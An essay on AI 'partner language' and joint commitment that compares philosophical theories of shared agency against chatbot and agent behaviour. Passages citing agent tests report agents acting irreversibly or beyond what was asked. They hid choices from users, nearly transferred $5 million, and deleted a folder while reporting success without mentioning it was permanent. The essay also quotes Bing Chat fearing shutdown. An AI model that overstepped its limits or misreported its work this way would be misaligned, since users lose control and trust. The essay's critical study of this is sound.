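# When an AI Says "We": Joint Commitment, Shared Plans and Promises Between People and Language Models

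## Advising someone and acting with them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and at first they could only reply. People asked them about jobs, money and marriages, then decided for themselves what to do. Many of these models can now also use tools. A developer connects the model to an email account or a file system, and the model's output triggers actions there. Programmers call a model that works this way an agent.

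Chatbots and agents both produce sentences such as "we've got this" or "let's get it done tonight". This is partner language, wording that presents the model as acting with the user. Sometimes it is accurate because the model is doing part of the work, but often the user is acting alone. The difference matters most when the act is hard to undo, and it has come up in lawsuits over deaths.

Suppose a woman who has had enough of her job tells a model at ten in the evening that she wants to resign by email tonight. An advisor might reply, "Check your notice period, and whether a bonus falls due this month. You lose nothing by waiting until morning and sending it then if you still want to leave." A model that speaks as a partner but has no access to her email might reply, "We're doing this tonight. I'm with you. Open the email and we'll get through it together." An agent connected to her account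 might reply, "The letter is in your drafts folder. I'll send it if you tell me to, but I can't get it back afterwards."

These replies differ both in what the model will do and in what it says it will do. The two may not match, so there are four combinations.

| | The words claim only advice | The words claim a part in the act |
|---|---|---|
| **The model only produces text** | "Here are the considerations." The words fit the role. | "We're doing this tonight." The claim is false: she alone will send the email. |
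| **The model sends the email** | "You may want to let your manager know", while the email goes out. The words hide an act. | "Tell me to send it and I will." The claim is true. |

Tests of agents have found something close to a model that acts while talking like an advisor. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents requests that fitted more than one item, so that going ahead meant choosing for the user. In one test, where the user could undo the action, eleven of the twelve agents that went ahead mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs. In a version where the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after cancelling. These agents fit the table only loosely, because they hid a choice and not the whole act. But the user is misled in a similar way, since she thinks she made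 a decision that the model made.

### The part the model plays

The table has two rows for clarity, but real systems fall between them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels, each named after what remains for the user to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant gives input while the agent takes the initiative. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. These terms are not used consistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside another in which the AI is the consultant and takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it. In both schemes,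 "collaborator" describes who controls the work, not whether the two parties are doing something together in the sense that interests philosophers.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain whether they would let a chatbot act for them as well as advise them. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their personal values, then read three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. For each of six tasks, including apologizing to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and sifting job applications, they then chose which of the chatbots, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. In five further situations, where a friend had asked for advice, they chose between writing back themselves and letting a chatbot draft a reply that they could edit.

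Participants turned down all three chatbots in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. They were more reluctant when the AI would do more, but in every role they still chose one of the chatbots most of the time. The task most like the resignation email is the apology, where "act" meant that the chatbot would write and send the message. Across the three personal-message tasks, including the apology, participants turned down all three chatbots in 37% of the choices about acting, almost the same rate as for tasks that affected other people.

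The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both questions used the same six tasks. The gap was 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 32. The drafting question used different situations, which may partly explain why it fell in the middle. All the choices were hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel in which all but one person already used chatbots. When asked about their actual habits, 106 of the 121 said they had asked a chatbot for advice on a personal decision, and 55 said they did so at least a few times a week. Consulting an AI is ordinary by now, and most of these participants could at least picture letting one act on a personal matter.

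Park and colleagues also found that when participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often (40%) picked the chatbot that used the participants' own values to argue for the opposite decision. This preference weakened when they considered which chatbot to use for new tasks. People may want some resistance from an advisor and less from a delegate, but the study did not measure whether participants were looking for a second opinion.

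The researchers varied the role but phrased every reply as advice. Each reply addressed the participant as "you" and ended with "So my advice would be to", followed by a recommendation. The experiment therefore cannot show how saying "we" would have affected participants' choices.

A model's wording can matter even when the model has no tools, because the user may act on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats a chatbot's failures as informational and an agent's as operational. On this account, the user of a chatbot notices the error and discards the output, and nothing outside the conversation changes, whereas an agent's actions have effects that outlast the conversation. This is a fair account of what the software does, but it assumes the user will weigh the reply before acting. The woman who reads "we're doing this tonight" and presses send loses her job, as she would if an agent had pressed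 it for her.

### What the words claim

Partner language comes in four forms, which often turn up in the same reply:

- An inclusive "we" takes in the listener: "We've put up with that place long enough."
- A shared plan gives the model and the user steps in a common course of action: "You paste in the letter, I check the tone, and at eleven we send it."
- A promise commits the model to doing something later: "I'll be here when your manager answers tomorrow."
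- A shared-fate claim puts the model in the path of the outcome: "If this goes badly, it goes badly for both of us."

The word "inclusive" is needed because "we" can also exclude the person addressed. When a company's chatbot writes "we have updated our terms", the "we" doesn't include the user, so the sentence isn't a claim about acting with her.

Real systems have produced most of this. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 outputs from 50 published sources and sorted the humanlike expressions in them into 19 types. One type covers relationships, and includes "we" used to put system and user in the same situation, as in a companion AI's remark "well at least we're outside!" Another covers intentions and plans, often beginning "I will". A third covers vulnerability, as when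 Microsoft's Bing Chat expressed fear for its own fate in text about being taken offline: "I hope they won't. I fear they will." None of the 19 types is specifically about sharing the user's fate, which is a reason to give the shared-fate claim its own name. The researchers picked outputs that somebody had already described as humanlike or harmful, so the collection shows that such wording occurs but not how often.

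The idea of a speech act helps explain what is wrong with a false "we". The term comes from the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act as one that a person can perform by meaning that she is performing it. Promising is a speech act because saying "I promise" can be enough to make a promise, but convincing is not, because saying that you are convincing someone isn't enough to convince them.

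An assertion is meant to describe how things are, and it fails if it is false. A promise commits the speaker to a future course of action. Austin called acts of this second kind, which include betting, *commissive*. In an old example, a man walks round a shop with a list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. But if the man has picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in his cart, whereas if the detective's list is wrong, the mistake is on the paper. Assertions are like the detective's list, while promises are like the husband's, because the world is supposed to come to match the words.

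"We're doing this tonight" is phrased as a report, like the detective's list, but at ten in the evening nothing has been sent, so the sentence is closer to a plan for her to carry out, with a commitment from the speaker attached. Hancher (1979), in *The classification of cooperative illocutionary acts*, pointed out that the standard lists of speech acts had neglected acts that both commit the speaker and press the hearer, such as offers, invitations and challenges. "Let's send it tonight" is another of these. A reader who takes it for encouragement may miss both the pressure and the commitment.

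Advising is harder to classify. One tradition, going back to the philosopher John Searle, treats it as a kind of assertion, in which the advisor states something relevant to the hearer's decision. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, argues instead that advising is joint practical thinking, or "collaborative deliberation". If he is right, even someone who only gives advice does something *with* the person who asks, and "let's think this through" could be true when a model says it, if a model can deliberate at all. The two may share the thinking even though only the person who asks decides and acts.

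So whether a "we" is true depends on its verb. If the model drafted the letter and she corrected it, "we wrote this" is a fair description. If an agent sends it on her instruction, "we sent it" is also fair, at least in a loose sense. "We quit" is always false, because resigning is a speech act that only the person who holds the post can perform.

### How far an act can be undone

Researchers who build agents have mostly stopped dividing acts into those that can be taken back and those that cannot, as people tend to do. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, credit earlier work on machine learning with establishing that reversibility comes in degrees. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort what an agent does with its tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An act is compensable if a known further step, with limited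 effort or expense, leads to a state the person accepts as equivalent. It is hard to recover if recovery takes another human being, an outside process or effort without a clear limit.

Emailing the draft to herself does the woman no harm. She can delete it, she needs nobody's permission, and no outsider has read it. These conditions are close to the ones Waghmare and Sufi set for restoring things exactly.

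Sending the letter tells her manager that she wanted to leave, and no later message can remove that knowledge. The scheme therefore counts anything deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Losing the job is a little easier to reverse, because an employer can agree to disregard the letter.

A British case shows why that agreement matters. Mr Omar, a supervisor at a legal advice centre, resigned during a row with his line manager in February 2020. He had resigned at least once before, but had reconsidered at his employer's invitation. This time the manager no longer wanted to work with him. Four days after the row he asked in writing to withdraw his resignation, and the employer refused. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), the judge held that nobody can take back a notice of resignation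 unless the other side agrees. But the words count as notice only if, when spoken, they would have looked "really intended" to a reasonable person in the recipient's position. The same rule applies to writing. She sent the case back for a fresh hearing because the first tribunal had not established enough of the facts. A model usually writes calm, correct prose, so a letter it wrote for the woman at her keyboard would probably look more deliberate than shouting in an office, and so be harder to disown.

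A large payment may be easy or nearly impossible to recover, depending on who received it and whether they cooperate. Agents do not reliably pause before steps that may be hard to reverse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one test in which only a lack of funds stopped a $5 million transfer, and another in which Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleted a whole folder of documents and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was permanent.

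The classes are a matter of judgement. When Sufi rated a sample of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the pair's draft list. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a result and who would have to help reverse it. Those facts also decide the matter for resignations.

An act is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. Death clearly meets this definition, but resignation is a borderline case that depends on the employer. Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility doesn't measure how bad an outcome is. Their scale would put an indiscreet email and a death in the same class.

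## What makes an action something we do together

Two people can truthfully say "we carried the table upstairs" even though neither carried it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, hardly anyone doubts that people act together. Philosophers disagree about what acting together consists of.

Movements alone can't make an action something we do together. Ludwig, a philosopher who works on collective action, retells an example from John Searle. People scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, each just to get out of the rain. In a second case, the people are dancers, and they run to the shelter as part of an outdoor performance. Someone watching from a distance might see no difference, but only the dancers are running together.

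The difference must lie in what the runners have in mind, or in something that has happened between them. Philosophers call this a shared intention. Michael Bratman explains it by each person's own plans, Margaret Gilbert by a commitment the parties make jointly, and Searle by a special kind of intention in each person's mind. To compare these accounts, suppose Ruth and Sam are carrying a heavy kitchen table up the stairs.

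### Bratman: plans that interlock

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) starts with one person's plans, using the example of Bratman's plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. He hasn't worked out how to get from the airport to her house, and he doesn't need to yet. But the plan already gives him a reason to look for a plane ticket, and it rules out a ticket to Paris for the same days. He would be irrational by his own standards if he never arranged a way to get there, bought both tickets, or kept reconsidering the trip without new information.

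Bratman's idea is that these ordinary pressures can coordinate two people as well as one, provided that their intentions have the right content and the right links. He gives five conditions, which apply to the table like this:

1. Each intends that the two of them carry the table upstairs. Ruth's intention covers the whole job and not only her end of it. To keep the definition from going in a circle, "carry" here means only that the two of them move the table, cooperatively or not.
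2. Each intends that this happen partly because the other intends it too.
3. Each intends that they do it through detailed plans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way. Ruth wants to go up backwards and Sam wants to rest on the landing. Those plans differ, but they fit together. If she is heading for the front bedroom and he is heading for the back one, their plans don't fit.
4. Other things equal, each will keep the intention as long as the other does, and only that long. Neither can lift the table alone, so if Sam gave up, Ruth would too.
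5. All of this is out in the open, so that each has evidence of what the other intends.

The fourth condition helps with an old puzzle about how Ruth can intend that *they* carry the table when she controls her own arms but not Sam's. Bratman answers that if Sam will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, she can be fairly confident that her own resolve will get the table upstairs. Sam is still free to change his mind, but Ruth has grounds for counting on him. The job may be impossible or no fun alone, or the two may have exchanged promises, though only the promises would create an obligation.

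The conditions also explain why Ruth would help if Sam got stuck at the turn of the stairs. Her intention includes Sam doing his part, so if he fails, her plan fails too. She has to find a way to make it work, just as Bratman has to find a way to get to Boston. She may also owe Sam help, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

Bratman's account may seem to require a lot of thinking. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has objected that it can't explain how very young children cooperate, because they don't yet understand other minds well enough. Bratman replies that even adults needn't have the required thoughts consciously. It may be enough that Ruth is disposed to react with "oh darn it!" when she notices that she has got in Sam's way. He also claims only that his conditions are *sufficient* for acting together. In 1993 he wrote "if and only if", but he later dropped the "only if". So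 two people who don't meet his conditions may still be acting together in some other way.

The 1992 paper that began this line of work was about cooperation in particular. In its reprinted form, Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, points out that two people can paint a house together without cooperating, for instance because neither knows about the other, or because neither cares. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, a short course paper, lists the three features that Bratman thought cooperation needs:

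- **Mutual responsiveness.** Each tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, and knows that the other is trying to do the same. Sam slows down when Ruth feels for the next step with her foot.
- **Commitment to the joint activity.** Each intends the activity itself, though they may have different reasons. Ruth wants a table upstairs, while Sam wants his hallway back.
- **Commitment to mutual support.** Each is prepared to help the other do their part. If Ruth's grip slips, Sam takes more of the weight.

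Force rules out cooperation because it bypasses the other person's will. In Bratman's example, one traveller plans to get them both to Boston by throwing the other into the trunk. Both would arrive, but the plan doesn't depend on what the second traveller intends, so it doesn't meet the second condition. Blomberg, another philosopher of joint action, holds that, at a minimum, people who share a cooperative intention can't rationally use physical force on each other to get the joint action done in a particular way.

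Deceit breaks other conditions. Suppose Sam tells Ruth that the table is going into her study, when he has already sold it to the lodger across the landing. She lifts willingly, and their movements fit together up to the top stair. But their plans for the last few yards conflict, and Sam knows this and needs to hide it from her while he uses her effort against her own plan.

Threats are harder to classify. Unlike the traveller in the trunk, a person who carries a table under threat does intend to carry it. In his 2014 book, Bratman allowed that people might share an intentional activity under coercion, though "cooperative" would be the wrong word for it.

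### Gilbert: a commitment with two authors

Gilbert thinks that no set of personal intentions, however well they fit together, amounts to acting together. *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) starts with Sue Jones, who is walking alone along a road when she notices a man in a black cloak about a foot away. They plainly aren't out for a walk together, and Gilbert adds one condition at a time to see when they would be.

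First, Sue recognizes the man as Jack Smith, and each is glad of the other's company, but neither knows how the other feels. They are not yet walking together. Next, it becomes obvious to both of them that each wants to go on walking beside the other. Gilbert tests whether they are now walking together, as many people would say, by asking what happens if Jack starts to draw ahead.

If Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and he pulls ahead, Sue can call after him that he'll have to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to. If they merely have the same goal and know it, she isn't. Walking off might be foolish of Jack, since he wants her company, and it might be unkind, but he never gave Sue a say in whether he does it. Announcing their goals wouldn't change this. Gilbert imagines two very literal-minded people telling each other, "My goal right now is to go on walking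 in your company." Each can now predict what the other will do, but neither owes the other anything.

An ordinary exchange does help. Jack coughs, then asks whether she is Sue Jones and whether she would mind if he joined her. She says she'd like some company. Now each has shown the other that they are willing to take on the goal jointly, and both know it.

Gilbert later called the result a joint commitment. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) says the basic kind forms when the parties openly express their readiness to be committed together, and this is common knowledge, meaning roughly that it is completely out in the open between them. They needn't make an explicit agreement. In another of Gilbert's examples, someone tells two people to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip.

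On Gilbert's account, Jack and Sue become committed only once both have expressed their readiness. Jack doesn't bind himself first and then wait for Sue to do the same. Together they make a single commitment, of which they are joint authors, rather than exchanging two separate promises.

First, when Ruth and Sam jointly commit to moving a table, neither can cancel the commitment alone. If Ruth had decided by herself to move the table, she could undo the decision by changing her mind, because it was hers. A joint commitment belongs to the pair, so it takes both of them to undo it. Either can still walk away, but that breaks the commitment without ending it.

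The second is that each gains the standing to demand that the other do their part, and to rebuke them if they don't. Gilbert adapts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand something with standing is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Ruth helped to settle what Sam ought to do, so if he puts down his end of the table and wanders off, she can call him back as someone with a say in the matter, which a neighbour watching from the doorway doesn't have.

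According to Gilbert, two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means acting, as far as they can, as a single person with that goal would. They act together when each, in light of that commitment, acts to advance the goal.

Gilbert also sets tests that she thinks any account of shared intention must pass. Under the *obligation criterion*, each party owes the others the actions the shared intention calls for. Under the *concurrence criterion*, each party needs the others' agreement to change or cancel the shared intention, or to drop out without fault, unless they have a special understanding. Gilbert illustrates both with Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops abruptly, Marta can demand an explanation. If he announces that he is going home, she may well feel that he should have asked her first.

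The exception for special understandings covers much of everyday life. In another of Gilbert's cases, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking, on the understanding that they'll do so for as long as it suits them both, so Fred has no grounds for complaint when Patty says she is stopping.

Marta may have the standing Gilbert describes to rebuke José and still be wrong to use it, for example if he is ill and she ought to ask how he feels. Gilbert also distinguishes the obligations of joint commitment from moral ones. On her view, people who jointly commit to something wicked owe each other their parts in it, even though they morally ought not to do those parts or demand them.

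Gilbert makes the strange claim that people can share a goal that none of them individually has. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway, and José secretly plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. In a reply to her, Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, argues that an intention is supposed to explain what people do. Marta's and José's private plans explain why they won't reach the bank. The agreement may explain why each would be open to criticism, but not what they do. Bratman seems right about what explains their behavior. If someone asked why the two never reached the bank, it would be odd to start with their shared goal of getting there. But if Marta found out about José's plan, she could still say "we agreed", and José would understand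 the complaint.

### Searle: a "we" in one person's head

Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, starts from the intuition that "we intend" can't be broken down into a set of "I intend"s. One analysis he criticizes is by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On their view, Ruth has a "we-intention" to carry the table if she intends to do her part and believes that the job is possible, that Sam intends to do his, and that Sam also believes it is possible.

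Searle's counterexample is a class of business school graduates. They have all learned that the best way to help humanity is to pursue their own selfish interests, so each sets out to get rich, believing the others will do the same. On Searle's reading, they meet all of Tuomela and Miller's conditions, yet they aren't cooperating. They would be cooperating if they had made a solemn pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way, even if each then spent the next thirty years exactly as they would have without the pact.

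Searle concludes that a we-intention is a basic kind of intention, and that each person's own part gets its meaning from it. *A Reading of John A. Searle's Collective Intentions and Actions* (Hoffman, 2003) gives the example "I'm pushing this car as part of our collective pushing". Similarly, Ruth begins with the thought that she and Sam are carrying the table, and lifts her end as her share of that, rather than starting with the thought of her own lifting and adding beliefs about Sam.

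Searle rules out a group mind. He holds that society consists of nothing but individuals, so every we-intention is in some individual's head. He also holds that what a person intends can't depend on whether she is right about the world. He therefore concludes that a brain in a vat, an imaginary brain kept alive and fed false experiences, could have a complete we-intention even if nobody else existed.

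Searle's account describes well how things are for someone who mistakenly believes they have a partner, even though it seems perverse for a theory of acting together to need only one person. Suppose Ruth is pushing a broken-down car at night. She thinks Sam is pushing on the other side, where she can't see him, but he has sat down on the kerb. On Searle's view, her intention is the same as it would be if Sam were pushing. She is wrong about Sam, and so she is also wrong about what she is doing, because she takes her pushing to be part of a joint push that isn't happening. She can't discover the mistake by examining her own mind. She may time her shoves to match the ones she thinks Sam is making, and she may keep going long after she would have given up if she had known she was alone.

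Bratman and Gilbert would describe that night differently. On Bratman's account, Ruth may have the kind of intention that a shared intention requires, but Sam has no matching intention for it to interlock with. On Gilbert's account, if Sam had said "right, let's push", he is breaking a joint commitment, and Ruth has standing to rebuke him when she finds him on the kerb. If she only assumed that he would help, they never had a joint commitment, and she has no such standing.

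Bratman objects that Searle leaves out the practical relations between the participants, which Bratman and Gilbert both treat as essential. The objection looks right about joint action, because Ruth can have a we-intention while Sam stays on the kerb. But it doesn't count against using Searle's account to describe someone who sincerely thinks that she is acting with another person. When Ruth says "we're pushing", she may be expressing her own intention accurately even if she is wrong that Sam is pushing with her.

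### Does acting together create obligations?

Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, divides the field into two camps. Non-normativists, such as Bratman and Searle, think people act together when their psychological states are related in the right way. Normativists, such as Gilbert, think joint action essentially involves normative relations, such as obligations, that can't be reduced to what each individual has in mind. Rachar describes these obligations as mutual and directed, meaning each party owes something to the other in particular.

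Both camps can agree that people who act together often owe each other something, but they disagree about whether acting together is enough to create that obligation.

Bratman thinks it isn't, and he offers several awkward cases. Two people might walk together for only a moment, or torture someone together. One might have coerced the other into taking part, or seriously deceived them. Or both might have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist, "but, no obligations". It is hard to see what single norm would produce an obligation in all of these cases.

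Bratman's other argument is that we can explain shared action without obligations. In a string quartet, the cellist keeps time with the viola player because she intends that they play the piece together by responding to each other. Bratman says that this intention, along with a great deal of skill, is enough to explain the playing. The musicians may also have obligations to each other, but the fans of Ayn Rand could form a good quartet without them. If someone claims that the players do owe each other something, Bratman asks which norm creates the obligation. One plausible candidate is a duty not to let down people you have led to rely on you, but that is a further moral principle, which needs its own defence.

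Gilbert has replied to several cases of this kind. In one of Bratman's earlier examples, two duet singers each publicly reserve the right to change their minds. Gilbert says they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. The same answer could cover the fans of Ayn Rand, who would hardly need to keep announcing that they had no obligations unless people would otherwise assume they did. On her view, the torturers do owe each other their parts, in her non-moral sense of owing.

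Gilbert takes the same view of coerced agreements, where it is harder to accept. Suppose a man says he will blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with him tomorrow, and you answer, "Okay, let's do it!" Gilbert holds that the two of you may now share an intention, and that you owe him the game. If you don't turn up, he has the standing to rebuke you, even though you may be right to stay away and he may be wrong to use that standing. Anyone who accepts this has to think of the obligation as a very thin one, which concerns who can address a complaint to whom and has little to do with whether the complaint deserves an answer.

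Gilbert's argument against the alternative is stronger. Suppose Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to shop, and halfway there Queenie says she isn't going any further. Rom might protest, "We're on our way to the shops!" That seems to be all the explanation he needs. He doesn't have to show that Queenie gave him an assurance or that he gave up something else to come, as a moral principle about reliance would require. Gilbert adds that such a principle could at most show that Queenie ought to keep walking, not that she owes it to Rom, so that he in particular can demand it. Personal intentions can't show that either, because people can drop their own intentions whenever they like.

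Bratman replies that everyday talk about acting together combines a rough idea of what the activity is with a rough idea of what people in it normally owe each other. He thinks Gilbert has described these obligations in detail and then treated them as part of what acting together is.

Gilbert and Bratman are to some extent answering different questions. Gilbert asks what people refer to when they say they are doing something together. Bratman wants a model of how two minds produce coordinated action. A survey can test Gilbert's claims about what people ordinarily understand, but it can't do much to settle Bratman's question.

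### What ordinary people think

Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar ran several such surveys. In their first studies, published in 2019, they found evidence against some of the intuitions that seemed to favour Bratman, though the results didn't directly support Gilbert. In a follow-up, *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, they argued that the earlier evidence showed normativists were on the right track about how people ordinarily understand joint action. People seemed to think that everyone in a joint action has a special status that obliges them to do what the action needs. The more closely a group seemed to be cooperating, the more obligated people thought its members were.

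The follow-up looked at which obligations people have in mind, and its results fit Gilbert's account less well. They cast doubt on the idea that someone who wants to leave a joint action needs the others' permission, and suggested a weaker duty to let the others know. On this view, José should tell Marta that he is going home, but he doesn't need her permission.

That supports Gilbert's obligation criterion and counts against her concurrence criterion. The concurrence criterion applies only where people have no special understanding about leaving, so Gilbert could reply that people who read about a casual walk assume that either walker may stop after saying so, as Patty and Fred did. But if people understand most ordinary joint activities that way, then the cases Gilbert calls special are the usual ones, and a duty to get permission is the exception.

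Löhr called the studies ground-breaking but disputed their conclusions. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar welcomed his suggestions about how to study the question but argued that his criticism rested partly on misreadings of the debate and of their paper. They also reported new experiments designed to address his criticisms, and they still concluded that the field needs a new form of normativism.

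A later study bears on Bratman's example of the torturers. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024) wrote new short stories to compare what people owe each other in moral and immoral joint actions. The immoral story seemed to make the obligations more salient, although the researchers had thought it natural to expect that immorality would cancel them. This fits Gilbert's view that the obligations aren't ordinary moral ones. It also fits a more mundane explanation, that partners in crime rely on each other more heavily because they have more to lose if one of them backs out.

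Bratman could accept all of these findings, because they concern what people believe about obligations, and he has never denied that people have such beliefs. Showing that the obligations are real, or that joint action can't exist without them, would still require a philosophical argument.

### What each account requires

The table lists what each account requires of every party. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, while Gilbert considers hers both necessary and sufficient. Searle's column gives the conditions for having a we-intention, which a person can have without any joint action.

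| | Bratman | Gilbert | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In each party's mind** | An intention that they do it together, by way of the other's intention and through plans that mesh | Readiness to be jointly committed; a matching personal goal isn't needed | A we-intention, from which the person's own part follows |
| **Between the parties** | They respond to each other, and each keeps the intention only while the other does | Each openly expresses readiness to the other | Nothing |
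| **Out in the open** | Their intentions and how these are linked | That both have expressed readiness | Nothing; the person may be wrong about the others |
| **Leaving alone** | Allowed, unless some separate obligation forbids it | A breach, unless they have an understanding that permits it | No rule |
| **What each owes the other** | Nothing simply because they share an intention | To do their part, and to answer to the other for it | Nothing simply because of the we-intention |
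| **If the partner doesn't exist** | No shared intention | No joint commitment | The we-intention is complete, but there is no joint action |

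## Whether a language model can be party to a joint commitment

Sam was able to help push the car even though he sat on the kerb, but a language model may not be the kind of thing that can act jointly with anyone. Between them, Bratman, Gilbert and Searle raise five requirements: intention, responsiveness to the other party, common knowledge, persistence and liability to rebuke. Whether a model meets them depends a good deal on whether the woman with the resignation letter is using a chat model without tools or an agent that can read and send her email, keep notes between conversations and start work at a set time.

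### Five requirements, two systems

An intention has to keep shaping what someone does after they form it. A chat model's output shows something like this within a conversation, because the software feeds the earlier exchange back into the model with each new message. If the plan is to send a letter at eleven, the replies at half past ten will usually fit that plan. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) cites experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish or finding the opposite of a word, and could start or stop the task by altering those states. Williams and Bayne cautiously conclude that such states may guide action in some of the ways intentions do. But a translation takes only seconds, and if the user closes the window at half past ten, the chat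 model does nothing at eleven. An AI agent that has the plan in a file and a timer to start it can still act on the plan then.

A chat model responds only to what the woman types. Its next reply changes if she says she is frightened, but it may still urge her to send the letter after she has sent it if she doesn't mention doing so. The agent can look in her sent folder. It can also help if she gets stuck, for instance by finding the right address, which is the kind of support Bratman thinks cooperation needs.

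Gilbert requires that each party's *readiness* be common knowledge. Both sides can see the whole conversation, but it shows only their words. A woman who reads "I'm with you" may think that the model will still be there when her manager replies. If so, she has a false belief about the model's readiness, and the two have no common knowledge of it. An agent can make its readiness clearer by showing her its list of scheduled tasks.

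Persistence depends partly on memory. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz pointed out in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that many chatbots kept nothing once the user closed the window. Some versions did carry information forward, but users might not have that feature or know whether they had it. Even a good memory isn't enough, though. A chat model that brings up a user's plan when she writes again a week later has remembered the plan but done nothing about it in the meantime.

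Tools and memory do least to make a language model liable to rebuke. Anyone can tell a chatbot off, and it will usually apologize. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if the people it deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that this requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but pressing the button hardly counts as a sanction, because the thermometer has nothing to lose. An agent that adds "check the address first" to its notes after a complaint responds to criticism far better than the thermometer does, but it doesn't seem to have any more to lose.

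### A joint goal that a program can hold

Computer scientists took up the question long before chatbots were common, because they wanted programs to work in teams. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) analysed intention in terms of when an agent can drop a goal. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extended the idea to two parties.

In one example, driver A leads the way until driver B knows how to get home, and both know that each will do his part as long as the other does. This resembles Bratman's fourth condition, but the arrangement breaks down easily. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The arrangement can also fail when neither driver gives up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

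The drivers lack a commitment to tell each other. Levesque and colleagues include this commitment in their definition of a *joint persistent goal*, which they also call a joint commitment, though in a different sense from Gilbert's. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* gives a fuller version of the definition that also covers the case where the goal has become pointless.

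Call the parties x and y, the goal p, and the reason for having it q. BEL and GOAL stand for what a party believes and wants, and MB stands for mutual belief. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. The parties have a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p isn't true yet: MB(x, y, ¬p).
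2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to come about: MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p)).
3. They mutually believe that each has a *weak achievement goal* (WAG), and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds: UNTIL [MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q)], MB(x, y, WAG(x, y, p, q) ∧ WAG(y, x, p, q)).

The duty to tell is part of the weak achievement goal, which a party can have in any of four ways. Here x is the agent, y is the woman, and p is the goal that her letter reaches her manager's inbox tonight. Her reason for resigning, q, includes the fact that nobody is offering to pay her to leave.

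| The agent's situation | In symbols | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't believe the letter has arrived | ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) | Works towards getting it there |
| It believes the letter has arrived | BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)) | Tells her: "It arrived at 11.02" |
| It finds that the company's mail system is down until morning | BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)) | Tells her: "It can't get there tonight" |
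| It finds a new email offering six months' pay to anyone who leaves | BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, ¬q)) | Tells her: "Read this before you decide" |

The woman has the same duties towards the agent. If she sends the letter from her phone, she has to let the agent know.

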